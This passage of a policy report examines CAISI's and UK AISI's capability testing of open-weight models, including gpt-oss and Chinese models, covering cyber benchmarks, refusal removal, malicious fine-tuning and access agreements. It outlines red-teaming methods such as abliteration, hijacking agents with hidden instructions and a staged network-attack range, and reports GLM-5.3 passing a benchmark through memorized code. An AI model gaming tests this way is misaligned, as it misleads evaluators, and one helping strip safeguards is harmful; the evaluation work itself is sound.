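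Eric Wallace described the aim as a rough "upper bound" on the possible harm, in a post that Infosecurity Magazine quoted. That is too strong if it means a limit on what anyone will ever do with the weights. The researchers themselves list several reasons why they may have fallen short:

- Their training data was small and left out important skills. For example, it had no real, previously unknown software flaws.
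- Their scaffolding was simple, and other researchers had got better results by dividing work among several AI agents.
- They did not try large-scale training on new text, which might have added missing knowledge.

Later attackers will also have better tools. For example, OpenAI used o3 to write some of the biology training data, and an attacker could use a newer model. The study is good evidence only of what a well-funded team could do with gpt-oss in August 2025.

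### What the outside reviewers asked for

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its method. The reviewers saw an early draft of the paper, details of the training data, and results from an earlier trial of malicious fine-tuning on o4-mini. They also had a one-hour question session with OpenAI's researchers. OpenAI counted 22 recommendations and acted on 11 of them, including 9 of the 12 that reviewers had marked as highly urgent.

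Some of these changed the study substantially. OpenAI added the training data on debugging procedures, created TroubleshootingBench, replaced an outdated virology test and tried stronger scaffolding. METR also reports that an earlier version of ProtocolQA, the test that mattered most for the High decision, had overestimated performance, and that OpenAI fixed it and ran the models again.

OpenAI rejected three of the urgent recommendations. One was to pick the best of several attempts on every test. OpenAI expected little gain from this because it had already tried something similar on some tests. Another was to drop ProtocolQA from the High decision because it represents real laboratory work imperfectly. OpenAI kept it because no other test gave the same information, which seems reasonable.

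The remaining proposal was to measure how much someone using closed models could gain by turning to an open model for the answers that closed models refuse to give. OpenAI replied that closed models rarely refused questions in its biology tests, so the measurement would reveal little. That may not hold for newer tests and models. In a later assessment, SecureBio found that two closed models, Opus 4 and GPT 5.4, refused between 35 and 90 percent of the questions in two of its test sets. An open model that answers those questions could be more useful to an attacker than its overall score suggests.

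METR made 17 recommendations of its own, and its table lists eight as implemented. OpenAI followed most of METR's advice about bringing out the model's abilities, but only two of its six proposals for additional tests. The most important disagreement was over METR's request for clear criteria for when a model counts as High. OpenAI first answered that it makes a holistic judgment, and later that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology. It did not share these thresholds with METR or explain how it had chosen them. An outsider can therefore check much of how OpenAI measured gpt-oss, but not how close the result came to stopping the release.

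The review was also narrow. OpenAI accepted only proposals it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether publishing the weights was a good idea. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve METR's public account. METR removed a reference to an unpublished draft at OpenAI's request, but says its conclusions did not change.

Testers have since used part of this method on closed models. In 2026, SecureBio tested several versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release, including the likely launch version and one without refusals (*GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*).

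### Whether CAISI had the model first

No public document shows that CAISI had access to gpt-oss before August 5. In the model card, OpenAI names METR, SecureBio and Kang as reviewers and SecureBio as an outside tester. In its announcement, OpenAI mentions "three independent expert groups." Wallace and colleagues thank the same three named reviewers, along with unnamed people and groups who gave feedback. None of these texts mentions CAISI or any other government office.

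CAISI could have asked to test gpt-oss before its release. Its August 2024 agreement with OpenAI covered major new models, but neither side has said whether gpt-oss counted as one. A private test is possible but seems unlikely, because OpenAI was eager to show that outsiders had examined its method and would have had reason to mention a government test. CAISI later used gpt-oss as a comparison model in its reports on Chinese models, but that required only the public download.

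OpenAI also offered $500,000 in prizes to members of the public who found safety problems. The challenge opened when gpt-oss was released, too late to affect the decision to publish it, though the findings could improve later models.

CAISI was working with OpenAI on a different problem during this period. NIST reported on September 25, in *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), that CAISI had helped OpenAI and Anthropic find security flaws in their advanced AI systems. CAISI worked with the UK AI Security Institute (formerly the UK AI Safety Institute), and both companies made improvements as a result. NIST did not name the systems or mention gpt-oss.

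Security work of this kind protects a product and its users from attackers, whereas the gpt-oss study measured how much a model could help attackers. A good result on one is weak evidence about the other. Timing also matters less for the security work, because OpenAI can still fix a hosted product after launch.

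## September 2025 to September 2026: what CAISI's tests of Chinese open models show it can measure

CAISI has published far more about Chinese open-weight models than about American ones. The Action Plan directed it to evaluate China's frontier models and publish the results. Because the leading Chinese developers release their weights, CAISI could start without anyone's agreement. The results also matter for American models, because CAISI could run the same tests on any model whose developer sent it the weights.

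CAISI published six assessments in just under a year, the fifth of them jointly with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI):

| Chinese model | Weights public | Assessment published | CAISI's main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Before the tests | September 30, 2025 | Behind the best American models, most of all in software and hacking |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 6, 2025 | December 12, 2025 | A modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1 |
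| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | May 1, 2026 | About 8 months behind overall |
| GLM-5.2 | June 16, 2026 | July 17, 2026 | Level with a February 2026 American model at hacking |
| Kimi K3 | Planned for July 27, 2026 | July 23, 2026 | Far below the strongest American models at hacking |
| GLM-5.3 | August 25, 2026 | September 17, 2026 | About 4 months behind at hacking |

The first two reports confirm that CAISI tested gpt-oss, but only after OpenAI had released it. In September 2025 CAISI compared the three DeepSeek models with GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. Some were public, and CAISI had built others with universities and federal agencies. The results came out eight weeks after gpt-oss did. CAISI used gpt-oss again when it tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. CAISI gave these scores, in percent, on two public sets of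 hacking tasks:

| Model | CVE-Bench | Cybench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (closed) | 65.6 | 73.5 |
| Opus 4 (closed) | 66.7 | 46.9 |
| gpt-oss (open) | 42.2 | 49.5 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (open) | 50.5 | 40.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 (open) | 36.7 | 40.0 |

gpt-oss beat DeepSeek V3.1 on both sets and split the two with Kimi K2 Thinking. So in late 2025, an American open-weight model was about as good at hacking as the best Chinese one that CAISI had tested. CAISI had the scores for a report on gpt-oss itself, but it used them as a yardstick for the Chinese models, and NIST's list of the center's news shows no separate assessment of gpt-oss. The main results tables in the 2026 reports don't include any American open-weight model.

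### How CAISI turns scores into months

CAISI often sums up a model by how many months it trails the American frontier. To calculate that number, it first has to combine results from dozens of models that did not all take the same tests. A plain average would favor models that had not taken the hard tests.

CAISI borrows a method from school testing, Item Response Theory, which estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question at the same time. Here the students are AI models and the questions are benchmark tasks. If model *i* has ability θᵢ and task *j* has difficulty δⱼ, the chance that the model solves the task is:

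pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − δⱼ)))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of solving it. CAISI estimates the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the recorded successes and failures, then converts the abilities into points. An extra 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten.

Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A model with a 20 percent chance on some task has odds of 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25. A model with 400 more points has ten times those odds, 2.5, which is a chance of 2.5 / 3.5, or about 71 percent. Another 400 points would raise the chance to about 96 percent. The same gap in points therefore changes the chance of success a lot on tasks of middling difficulty and very little on tasks that both models nearly always solve or nearly always fail.

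CAISI (2026) scored DeepSeek V4 Pro at 800 points and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260, each plus or minus 28. The 460-point gap means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times V4 Pro's. If V4 Pro solves a task one time in five, GPT-5.5 should solve it almost four times in five. CAISI also measured the gap in time by comparing V4 Pro with older American models, and found that it performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier.

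DeepSeek's own figures suggested a much smaller lag, with V4 Pro roughly level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI responded that DeepSeek had selected the benchmarks in its technical report, while CAISI had committed to its own set in advance and included two that were not public. One of those two, PortBench, tests whether a model can rewrite a program in another programming language. V4 Pro scored 44 percent on it and GPT-5.5 scored 78. On GPQA, the public set of science questions, they scored 90 and 96.

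Those results would fit with DeepSeek having tuned its model to well-known tests, but PortBench may just be harder and leave more room for a difference. CAISI's advance commitment is a good answer to the charge that it picked tests to make China look weak, but the test suite changes from report to report. CAISI used CVE-Bench and Cybench in 2025, a new set of hacking puzzles in May 2026, and a test of exploit writing in July.

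The eight-month figure is also a weak measure of hacking ability. CAISI gave equal weight to five subjects, including mathematics and abstract reasoning, so cybersecurity counted for a fifth of the total. Its only cyber result for V4 Pro was a score of 32 percent, which it estimated from a subset of the tasks using the same statistical model. In July it began reporting cyber ability on a separate scale, which is far more useful for judging a threat.

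Even on a cyber scale, a lag measured in months can understate the gap in ability. If an American company makes a sudden leap, the lag doesn't reflect it right away, because it grows only as time passes. GLM-5.2 was about four months behind by CAISI's cyber measure. Yet on the exploit test it scored well under half of what CAISI measured for Claude Mythos Preview, a closed model that Anthropic had announced two months before GLM-5.2 came out.

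### What CAISI can do with the weights

CAISI described its methods most fully for GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI). According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), testers downloaded the weights from Hugging Face and ran them on CAISI's own cloud servers, using several kinds of high-end NVIDIA processors. They used a compressed version because Z.ai seemed to serve that version to its customers.

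Mistakes in setting up a model can make it look weaker than it is, so CAISI first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores. On the mathematics tests, leaving out a short formatting instruction that Z.ai recommended lowered scores by 5 to 10 percent.

CAISI used two public benchmarks for the cyber tests. CTF-Archive is CAISI's own collection of 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges from a platform at Arizona State University. ExploitBench, from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, covers 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome.

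In each ExploitBench task, the model gets a flawed version of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. The patch shows where the flaw is, so the benchmark measures skill at writing exploits rather than finding unknown flaws.

The benchmark has 16 markers of progress for each task. A model earns the first ones by reaching the flawed code and making the program crash. Later ones require it to read and write memory it should not be able to access. The highest is arbitrary code execution, where the attacker can run any code on the target. The overall score is the percentage of all available markers that the model earns, so a model could score 30 percent without completing a single exploit.

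CAISI reported these results, in percent:

| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open) | 21.4 | 39.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open) | Not tested | 32 (estimated) |
| Opus 4.8 (closed) | 38.1 | 48.4 |
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | 40.7 | 70.5 |
| Mythos Preview (closed) | 57.2 | 65.6 |

CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at hacking when it was released, but significantly weaker than the best closed American models. This was more cautious than some early coverage, such as Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), which described the model as rivaling Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 as an agent at roughly half the cost. Both accounts could be right, since an agent can be very good at office work or ordinary programming and still fail at browser exploits. However, GLM-5.2 also trailed Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 by a wide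 margin on CAISI's private programming test.

The comparison of abilities looks fair on the whole. CAISI tested the closed models with their outside filters switched off, so refusals by those filters did not lower the American scores. It left the refusal training in all the models, which could have lowered GLM-5.2's scores, but GLM-5.2 never refused when CAISI checked it on ten ExploitBench tasks.

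CAISI made only a modest effort to draw out the model's abilities. It used a standard agent program, limited each ExploitBench task to 300 messages from the model, and did no further training. These restrictions make models easier to compare, but they also make the scores only a lower limit on what GLM-5.2 can do.

CAISI (2026) finished its assessment on July 8, about three weeks after Z.ai published the weights on June 16, and released it on July 17. An American developer who sent weights a month before launch could therefore expect a similar cyber assessment before the release date, although it would not include malicious fine-tuning, which takes longer.

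### Kimi K3, tested before its weights were public

Moonshot launched its next model, Kimi K3, as a hosted service on July 16, 2026, and planned to publish the weights by July 27. UK AISI and CAISI published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on July 23. It is the only one of the six assessments published before the model's weights.

K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, against 24 percent for GLM-5.2. The strongest American models averaged 76.2 percent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber*. K3 achieved arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 tasks, while the strongest models managed it on 20 on average. Even allowing for the small number of tasks, that is a clear difference. (The earlier GLM-5.2 report had given that model 21.4 percent. The two institutes did not explain the change, which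 is a reminder not to make much of gaps of a few points between reports.)

The institutes also tested K3 on a cyber range called "The Last Ones," which simulates a company network with about 20 computers in four separate sections. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. The model starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

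According to TechInformed, the steps begin with scouting the network and breaking into a website. The model then has to steal passwords, move from computer to computer, take apart an unfamiliar program, tamper with the system that the company uses to build its software, and finally copy out the data. The later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, so a model that completes half of the steps has done less than half of the work.

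K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models had done so in six and seven of ten.

Ten attempts are too few to show how reliable K3 is. The 95 percent Wilson interval, a standard way to estimate a success rate from few trials, runs from about 2 to 40 percent for one success in ten and from about 31 to 83 percent for six in ten. The intervals overlap slightly, so the completions alone are not overwhelming evidence that the closed model was better. The average number of steps is better evidence because it also uses what happened in the failed attempts.

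The intervals account only for chance variation between repeated attempts on this one network. They don't measure how K3 would do on a different network, which no statistical method could estimate without data from more ranges.

One completion still shows that K3 can finish the range. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directed it and gave it initial access. They also noted that the range has no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a path its designers deliberately included. Even so, a 10 percent success rate might be enough for a criminal who can try many neglected networks.

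K3's results also show why testers shouldn't infer hacking ability from general ability. The Decoder noted that K3 did much better on general benchmarks than on cyber ones, and suggested that distillation might be the reason: Moonshot may have trained K3 on the outputs of another company's model. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had accused Moonshot of doing this with Anthropic's Fable model. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Fable's answers would have been trained on few examples of advanced hacking. The accusation is unproven, and distillation is only a guess at the cause of the gap.

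K3 showed that government testers can produce useful cyber results between a model's hosted launch and the release of its weights. The tests took a week, which left Moonshot up to four days when it could still have postponed that release.

The test of K3 was much narrower than that of GLM-5.2. The institutes ran only some cyber tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model, and they estimated K3's overall cyber score from ExploitBench alone, which widened its margin of error. Without the weights, they couldn't remove K3's refusals or train it further. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of the attacks, but a hosted test of a model with stronger refusals could miss most of the danger. An American developer could avoid these problems by giving CAISI the weights privately before the launch.

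CAISI published more slowly the next time. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 as a hosted service on August 14. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company was holding back the weights for two weeks of safety work because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws. Z.ai released the weights on August 25, three days early, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. CAISI's assessment appeared on September 17, more than three weeks later. CAISI may have shared results within the government before then, but it published none during the eleven days when the weights were still private.

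### Other estimates of the gap

UK AISI's own July 2026 study, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, is a useful check on CAISI's results. Testers gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks, which ranged from ones a data analyst could solve to ones that need ten years of experience. They also used cyber ranges, including The Last Ones.

On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, which came out four months before it. CAISI had also matched GLM-5.2 with Opus 4.6, using different tasks, which is good evidence that both institutes measured a real ability. On the range, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. UK AISI put more weight on the short tasks because it has many of them and only a few ranges. It also couldn't tell whether models got stuck on the range because they lacked hacking skill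 or because they struggle with any long project.

The two institutes differ more on DeepSeek V4 Pro. UK AISI put it five months behind on short hacking tasks, while CAISI put it eight months behind across all subjects. On the range, V4 Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best at hacking even when it was new. A single figure for the lag can hide a lot of this variation.

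UK AISI also found that the gap was shrinking. Open models from January to September 2025 had trailed closed models by 6 to 10 months, and the two new ones trailed by 4 to 7 months. That shortens the warning time NTIA had hoped to get from watching closed models. The real gap may be smaller, because UK AISI made no special effort to get the most out of the open models, though it repeated the short tests with 20 times as many tokens per task and each open model still matched the same closed models.

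The open models were also cheaper to run. At the companies' advertised prices, one full attempt at a range cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. An attacker could try V4 Pro about 70 times for the price of one attempt with Opus, which would be very good value for an attack that V4 Pro completes occasionally but not for one it never completes.

The study is not fully independent of CAISI's work, since the two institutes cooperate closely and used the same range for K3. Estimates from outside government vary more. *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, in The Straits Times, reports that NIST put GLM-5.3 about four months behind American systems. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* bases its longer estimate on a cyber index from the research group Epoch AI. Because these estimates rest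 on different tests, a difference of two or three months between them is a poor basis for planning.

Anthropic's results for GLM-5.3 were more alarming. Its researchers made ten attempts at each of the 41 ExploitBench tasks. Kumari (2026) reports in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that GLM-5.3 built complete exploits in 50 of the 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. In the July assessment, neither GLM-5.2 nor K3 had built a complete browser exploit, which was the most reassuring finding about K3. About a month later, that limit no longer applied to all open-weight models.

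Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has argued for caution about open weights, so it had reasons to publicize this result. But CAISI also judged GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model at hacking, and Z.ai itself had warned about the model before publishing it. Irregular, a firm that tests AI models for security risks, reported that GLM-5.3 completed three of its 13 attack scenarios at least once, the best result of any open-weight model it had tested. GPT-6 Astra, a closed OpenAI model, completed nine of ten in a different test.

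Irregular also found a problem that affects many cyber benchmarks. It planted flaws in open-source programs and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. In about 80 percent of the successful runs that Irregular examined, the model had used code memorized in training, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). A model that has memorized the original program can detect the change without identifying why it is dangerous. Disconnecting the model from the internet does not prevent this, because the code is in its weights.

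ExploitBench could have a similar weakness, because V8 is open-source and people have written publicly about its past flaws. CTF-Archive is also public. If one model has memorized more of this material than another, the comparison will favor that model. CAISI reduced this problem in software engineering by building PortBench and keeping it private, and it would make sense to do the same for hacking. CAISI used some private benchmarks in 2025, but both cyber benchmarks in the GLM-5.2 report were public.

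### Politics, prices and the choice of rivals

The first DeepSeek report had an obvious political purpose. Commerce Secretary Lutnick presented it as a contest between American and "adversary AI" and said it was clear that "American AI dominates." A reader could reasonably wonder whether CAISI chose comparisons that would produce this result. Hansen (2025), in *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags*, pointed out that the American models in the comparison did not include Grok, from Elon Musk's xAI, though others had found that Grok generated misinformation and hateful language.

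Leaving out Grok could have made the American average on safety look better, but it would not have changed the finding that the best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on nearly every benchmark. Adding another American model cannot lower the best American score.

The price comparison was easier to dispute because the result depends heavily on which American model the testers choose. CAISI reported that one American model cost 35 percent less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. In May 2026, CAISI explained how it chose an American model to compare with DeepSeek V4 Pro. It ruled out models that performed significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks.

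CAISI published that result even though it did not fit Lutnick's earlier message. It also reported that GLM-5.2 seemed better than other Chinese open-weight models at resisting hijacking, in which someone hides malicious instructions in an email or document that an AI agent reads. None of the 31 public hijacking methods CAISI tried on GLM-5.2 worked. In 2025, agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model had been 12 times as likely as those on American frontier models to follow such instructions. These later reports make it harder to dismiss CAISI's measurements as propaganda, whatever officials say in the press releases.

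The safeguard tests still favor closed American models, because CAISI left their outside filters on and tested the Chinese models without any. CAISI says this matches what the public would encounter, since nobody who runs GLM-5.2 at home has to add a filter. That is a sensible way to measure how easily people can misuse a model today. But it provides little evidence about whether Chinese developers train their models less carefully, because it compares a model plus its filters with a model alone. An American open-weight model would have the same disadvantage.

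### Biology and chemistry

CAISI's public evidence is much weaker for biological and chemical weapons than for hacking. In biology, the GLM-5.2 report covers how the model responds to a private set of sensitive questions that CAISI wrote. Other AI models graded whether GLM-5.2 complied and how many relevant details it gave. GLM-5.2 answered more often than the American models and less often than the other Chinese ones.

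CAISI states that this test measures compliance and detail but not accuracy. A model that gives correct instructions could get the same score as one that gives long, confident instructions that would never work, if both use the expected technical terms. A model that is able to give correct instructions but refuses would get the best score, a problem that OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss had already exposed.

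The cyber results for GLM-5.2 show the same weakness of refusal tests. The model refused most of the 30 plainly malicious requests CAISI gave it, and public jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But when CAISI asked it to develop working exploits on ten ExploitBench tasks, without the malicious wording, it never refused. Anyone who saw only the first result would have been badly mistaken about how the model behaves. CAISI could compare the refusals with a test of what the model can do in hacking, but it published no such test for biological weapons.

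CAISI did give several of the models general science tests that include biology and chemistry. GLM-5.2 scored 74.5 percent on FrontierScience, a set of olympiad problems, and 91.4 percent on GPQA, compared with 79.5 and 90.9 percent for Opus 4.8. These results show that the Chinese model's general scientific knowledge is close to that of a leading American model. The tests don't measure whether it can guide a beginner through a failed laboratory procedure, which, if anything, the close scores make more important to find out.

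CAISI's published summaries for the models from DeepSeek R1 to Kimi K3, and its full report on GLM-5.2, include no tests of whether a model can help with chemical weapons, no laboratory studies with human volunteers and no malicious fine-tuning. The K3 assessment covered only hacking.

CAISI may still be able to do such work. Its predecessor tested the biological abilities of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 in 2024, and officials have good reason to keep some results private, because a detailed public account of which weapons tasks a freely available model can handle would help attackers. Outsiders can judge CAISI's skill at cyber testing from its published work, but they have to take its skill at biological and chemical testing largely on trust.

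Removing a model's refusals takes much less work than malicious fine-tuning, but CAISI did not report doing that either. It wrote that it did not test any version of GLM-5.2 without the built-in safeguards, and acknowledged that its results therefore show only how easily the model can be misused through prompts. When Anthropic's researchers tested GLM-5.3, they made an abliterated copy, which refused less and kept most of the model's ordinary abilities. They published their results five weeks after the weights came out (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). CAISI had GLM-5.2 running on its own servers and could have made such a copy without asking Z.ai.

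## May 2026: access agreements with five developers, and the staff and facilities behind them

CAISI needs the developer's cooperation to see an American model before its release. On May 5, 2026, it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow such access. It had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to match Lutnick's instructions and those in the Action Plan.

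The five developers did not include Meta, whose Llama models had been the best-known American open-weight models for years, or Nvidia, which publishes the Nemotron models. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* concluded that every major American frontier lab was now taking part, which is true only if Meta doesn't count as one.

The day before the announcement, news outlets reported that the administration was considering an executive order to make pre-release review mandatory, because Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed officials. The companies must already have been negotiating by then, but the prospect of compulsory testing may have made a voluntary agreement more attractive.

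### What the agreements allow

The public knows the terms mainly from NIST's announcement. CAISI may test a company's models before and after release, often with safeguards reduced or removed, and do joint research with the company. Staff from other agencies may take part in the tests, and the company can use the findings to improve its product.

The agreements also support testing in classified environments. This matters most for weapons, because testers may have to compare a model's advice with secret government information to know whether it would work. An open-weight model is technically well suited to such tests, since staff can copy its files onto a computer with no outside connection. For a closed model, the developer would have to let the weights, its most valuable asset, leave its servers.

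If testers find a problem during a classified test, however, they may not be able to explain it to anyone without a security clearance. A company the size of Microsoft employs people with clearances, but a start-up with 50 employees may have none. It would then have to decide whether to delay a launch based on a warning without details.

NIST has not published the agreements themselves, so several important terms are unknown:

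- how many days or weeks before a launch the developer has to provide the model
- whether it has to submit every major model or can choose which ones to send
- whether CAISI receives the weights or only uses the model on the developer's servers
- what the developer has to do after a bad result

The last of these terms may not exist. CAISI cannot block a release, so a bad result probably leads to nothing more formal than a discussion with the company. Other officials have stronger powers, such as the export controls the administration imposed on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models in 2026. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, but its results had little influence on the decision. Those with more influence included the White House chief of staff, the Treasury secretary and several business leaders.

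Export controls of this kind would come too late for an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

### Whether the terms could cover an open model

Four of the five companies publish weights. OpenAI has gpt-oss, Google has the Gemma models, Microsoft has the Phi models, and xAI has released older versions of Grok. Only Anthropic keeps all its models closed. Yet NIST did not mention open weights in the announcement.

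The published terms don't exclude open-weight models either. NIST refers to "AI models" and "commercial AI systems," which covers models a company plans to give away as well as those it plans to sell. It also describes the agreements as flexible enough to keep up with a fast-changing field. If Google wanted CAISI to test the next Gemma, the May agreement would very likely allow it.

A test under these terms may not be good enough for an open-weight release. To test malicious fine-tuning, CAISI would need more than a version of the model without safeguards, and the published terms don't promise it the weights. It would also need to know whether and when the company intended to publish them. A company might submit a model as an ordinary hosted product, fix a few problems, and decide six months later to release the weights. CAISI would then have tested the model for the wrong kind of release,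 and the published terms wouldn't require the company to submit it again.

A developer of open models has less to lose than a developer of closed ones if unreleased weights are stolen from a government computer, because it plans to publish them anyway. A theft three weeks before publication would mainly spoil the launch, while the owner of a closed model could lose an asset worth billions of dollars. But the theft of an open model could still do harm if it happened before the developer had fixed a danger that the testers found.

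Testing also depends on which models the companies think are worth sending. The 2024 agreements covered "major new models." Google's Gemma models are smaller than its closed Gemini models, and Google could reasonably decide that a Gemma release is not major because CAISI has already seen a stronger model. That reasoning is sound for measuring the most American AI can do, but not for judging the risk of a model whose safeguards anyone can remove.

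### What the 40 evaluations can and cannot show

NIST reported in May that CAISI had completed "more than 40 such evaluations," including some of unreleased state-of-the-art models. Most press coverage of the agreements includes this number, but NIST's wording doesn't support treating it as a count of pre-release tests of American models.

The phrase "such evaluations" could include evaluations before release, assessments after release, and "other research," since the previous sentence mentions all three. The total may also include Chinese models, which CAISI tested without any agreement.

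NIST also did not define what counts as one evaluation. The 2024 test of o1 in three areas could count as one evaluation or three. The first DeepSeek report, which covered three Chinese and four American models, could count as one, three or seven.

By May 5, CAISI and its predecessor had published results on seven models that were the main subject of a test: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, o1, three DeepSeek models, Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro. If each evaluation covered one model, more than 30 models remain unidentified, and an American open-weight model could be among them. gpt-oss could also be counted in the total because CAISI compared it with DeepSeek models.

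The 40 evaluations average around two a month over the roughly 20 months since CAISI's predecessor signed the first agreements at the end of August 2024, so CAISI has had regular practice. To learn anything about open models from the total, readers would need to know how many of the evaluations took place before release, and in how many of those cases the developer later published the weights. NIST could release both numbers without naming a company or revealing any results.

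Drawing conclusions from what CAISI doesn't publish has since become harder. In a June 26 letter, the Office of Senator Budd (2026) asked two White House officials about reports that the government had told CAISI to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. Transformer also reported that the administration had stopped the publications in June. But CAISI published assessments of Chinese models in July and September, so the restriction either did not cover those or did not last. If it covered American models, CAISI could have tested an open one in autumn 2026 without the public knowing.

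### Developers outside the five

No public announcement up to December 2026 shows that Meta, Nvidia or Reflection AI had joined the five companies. On October 4, Olson (2026), in *Powerful open model is set to shake up AI race*, reported that Reflection, an American start-up backed by Nvidia, planned a powerful open-weight model. Reflection unveiled the model, Beam, the next day. Its chief executive believes people can own intelligence only if it is open, according to Constantin (2026) in *Reflection’s first open-weight model, Beam, aims at China’s GLM-5.2*.

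The comparison with GLM-5.2 matters because that model did so well on CAISI's hacking tests. An American model that can compete with it in general ability may not be as good at hacking, but CAISI would want to check such a model before release.

It is less clear whether Arcee (another American start-up) or the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2, a nonprofit in Seattle) has an agreement. Small developers get less press coverage, and a company can let CAISI test a single model without joining a program that NIST announces.

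Transformer reported that in May Commerce removed, without explanation, a section of its website about the deals with Google, Microsoft and xAI. The removal makes the lack of a later announcement weaker evidence that no other developer signed. It doesn't mean the deals ended, and in November NIST still listed voluntary agreements with developers among the center's tasks.

### Money and people

CAISI received $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer reports that CAISI also has a $10 million loan from the federal Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades to government technology. CAISI is spreading the loan over two years, which gives it about $15 million for 2026.

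In budget slides from June 2026, NIST proposed raising CAISI's funding from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027. The House science committee unanimously approved a bill, sponsored by Representative Jay Obernolte, that would give CAISI $20 million a year and make the center permanent by law. Obernolte thinks CAISI will eventually need about $100 million a year.

| | Amount per year |
|---|---|
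| CAISI's appropriation, fiscal 2024 to 2026 | $10 million |
| CAISI in 2026, with the loan | about $15 million |
| Obernolte's bill | $20 million |
| NIST's plan for fiscal 2027 | $28 million |
| UK AISI, from press comparisons | about $80–90 million |
| Obernolte's estimate of what CAISI needs | about $100 million |

The British figure is an estimate from two published ratios. The Associated Press, in the story that ABC News carried in November, put CAISI's budget at $10 million, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's, which implies a British budget of about $80 million. Transformer put CAISI's funding at about $15 million and the British funding at almost six times that, which implies just under $90 million. The ratios differ mainly because the two reports used different figures for CAISI.

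NIST does not give a headcount for CAISI on the center's public page. Transformer reported that UK AISI has more than three times as many staff. The budget also sets a rough limit. If each employee costs $250,000 a year in pay, benefits and overheads, $10 million would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computers. (The $250,000 is an assumption, and staff on loan from other agencies would not count against the budget.)

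CAISI's existing staff are well regarded and include Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety, who formerly led model alignment work at OpenAI. Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress in July that such experts are hard to recruit because private companies pay them far more. He suggested bringing them in for limited tours of duty. That could work well for testing, where recent experience at a frontier lab is valuable, but CAISI would keep losing the people who know its methods best.

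CAISI has already lost several directors. In April 2026, Commerce chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, and pushed him out after four days. He had moved across the country and given up his Anthropic shares to take the job. A Commerce official told The Daily Signal only that the department had decided to go in a different direction (*Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, 2026). The Washington Post reported that White House officials objected to his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the administration.

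His replacement was Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. Fall announced the May agreements, but Commerce confirmed on July 20 that he was resigning after three months, as Axios' *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (2026) reported. NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then took over as acting director, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. As of early November, CAISI still had no permanent head.

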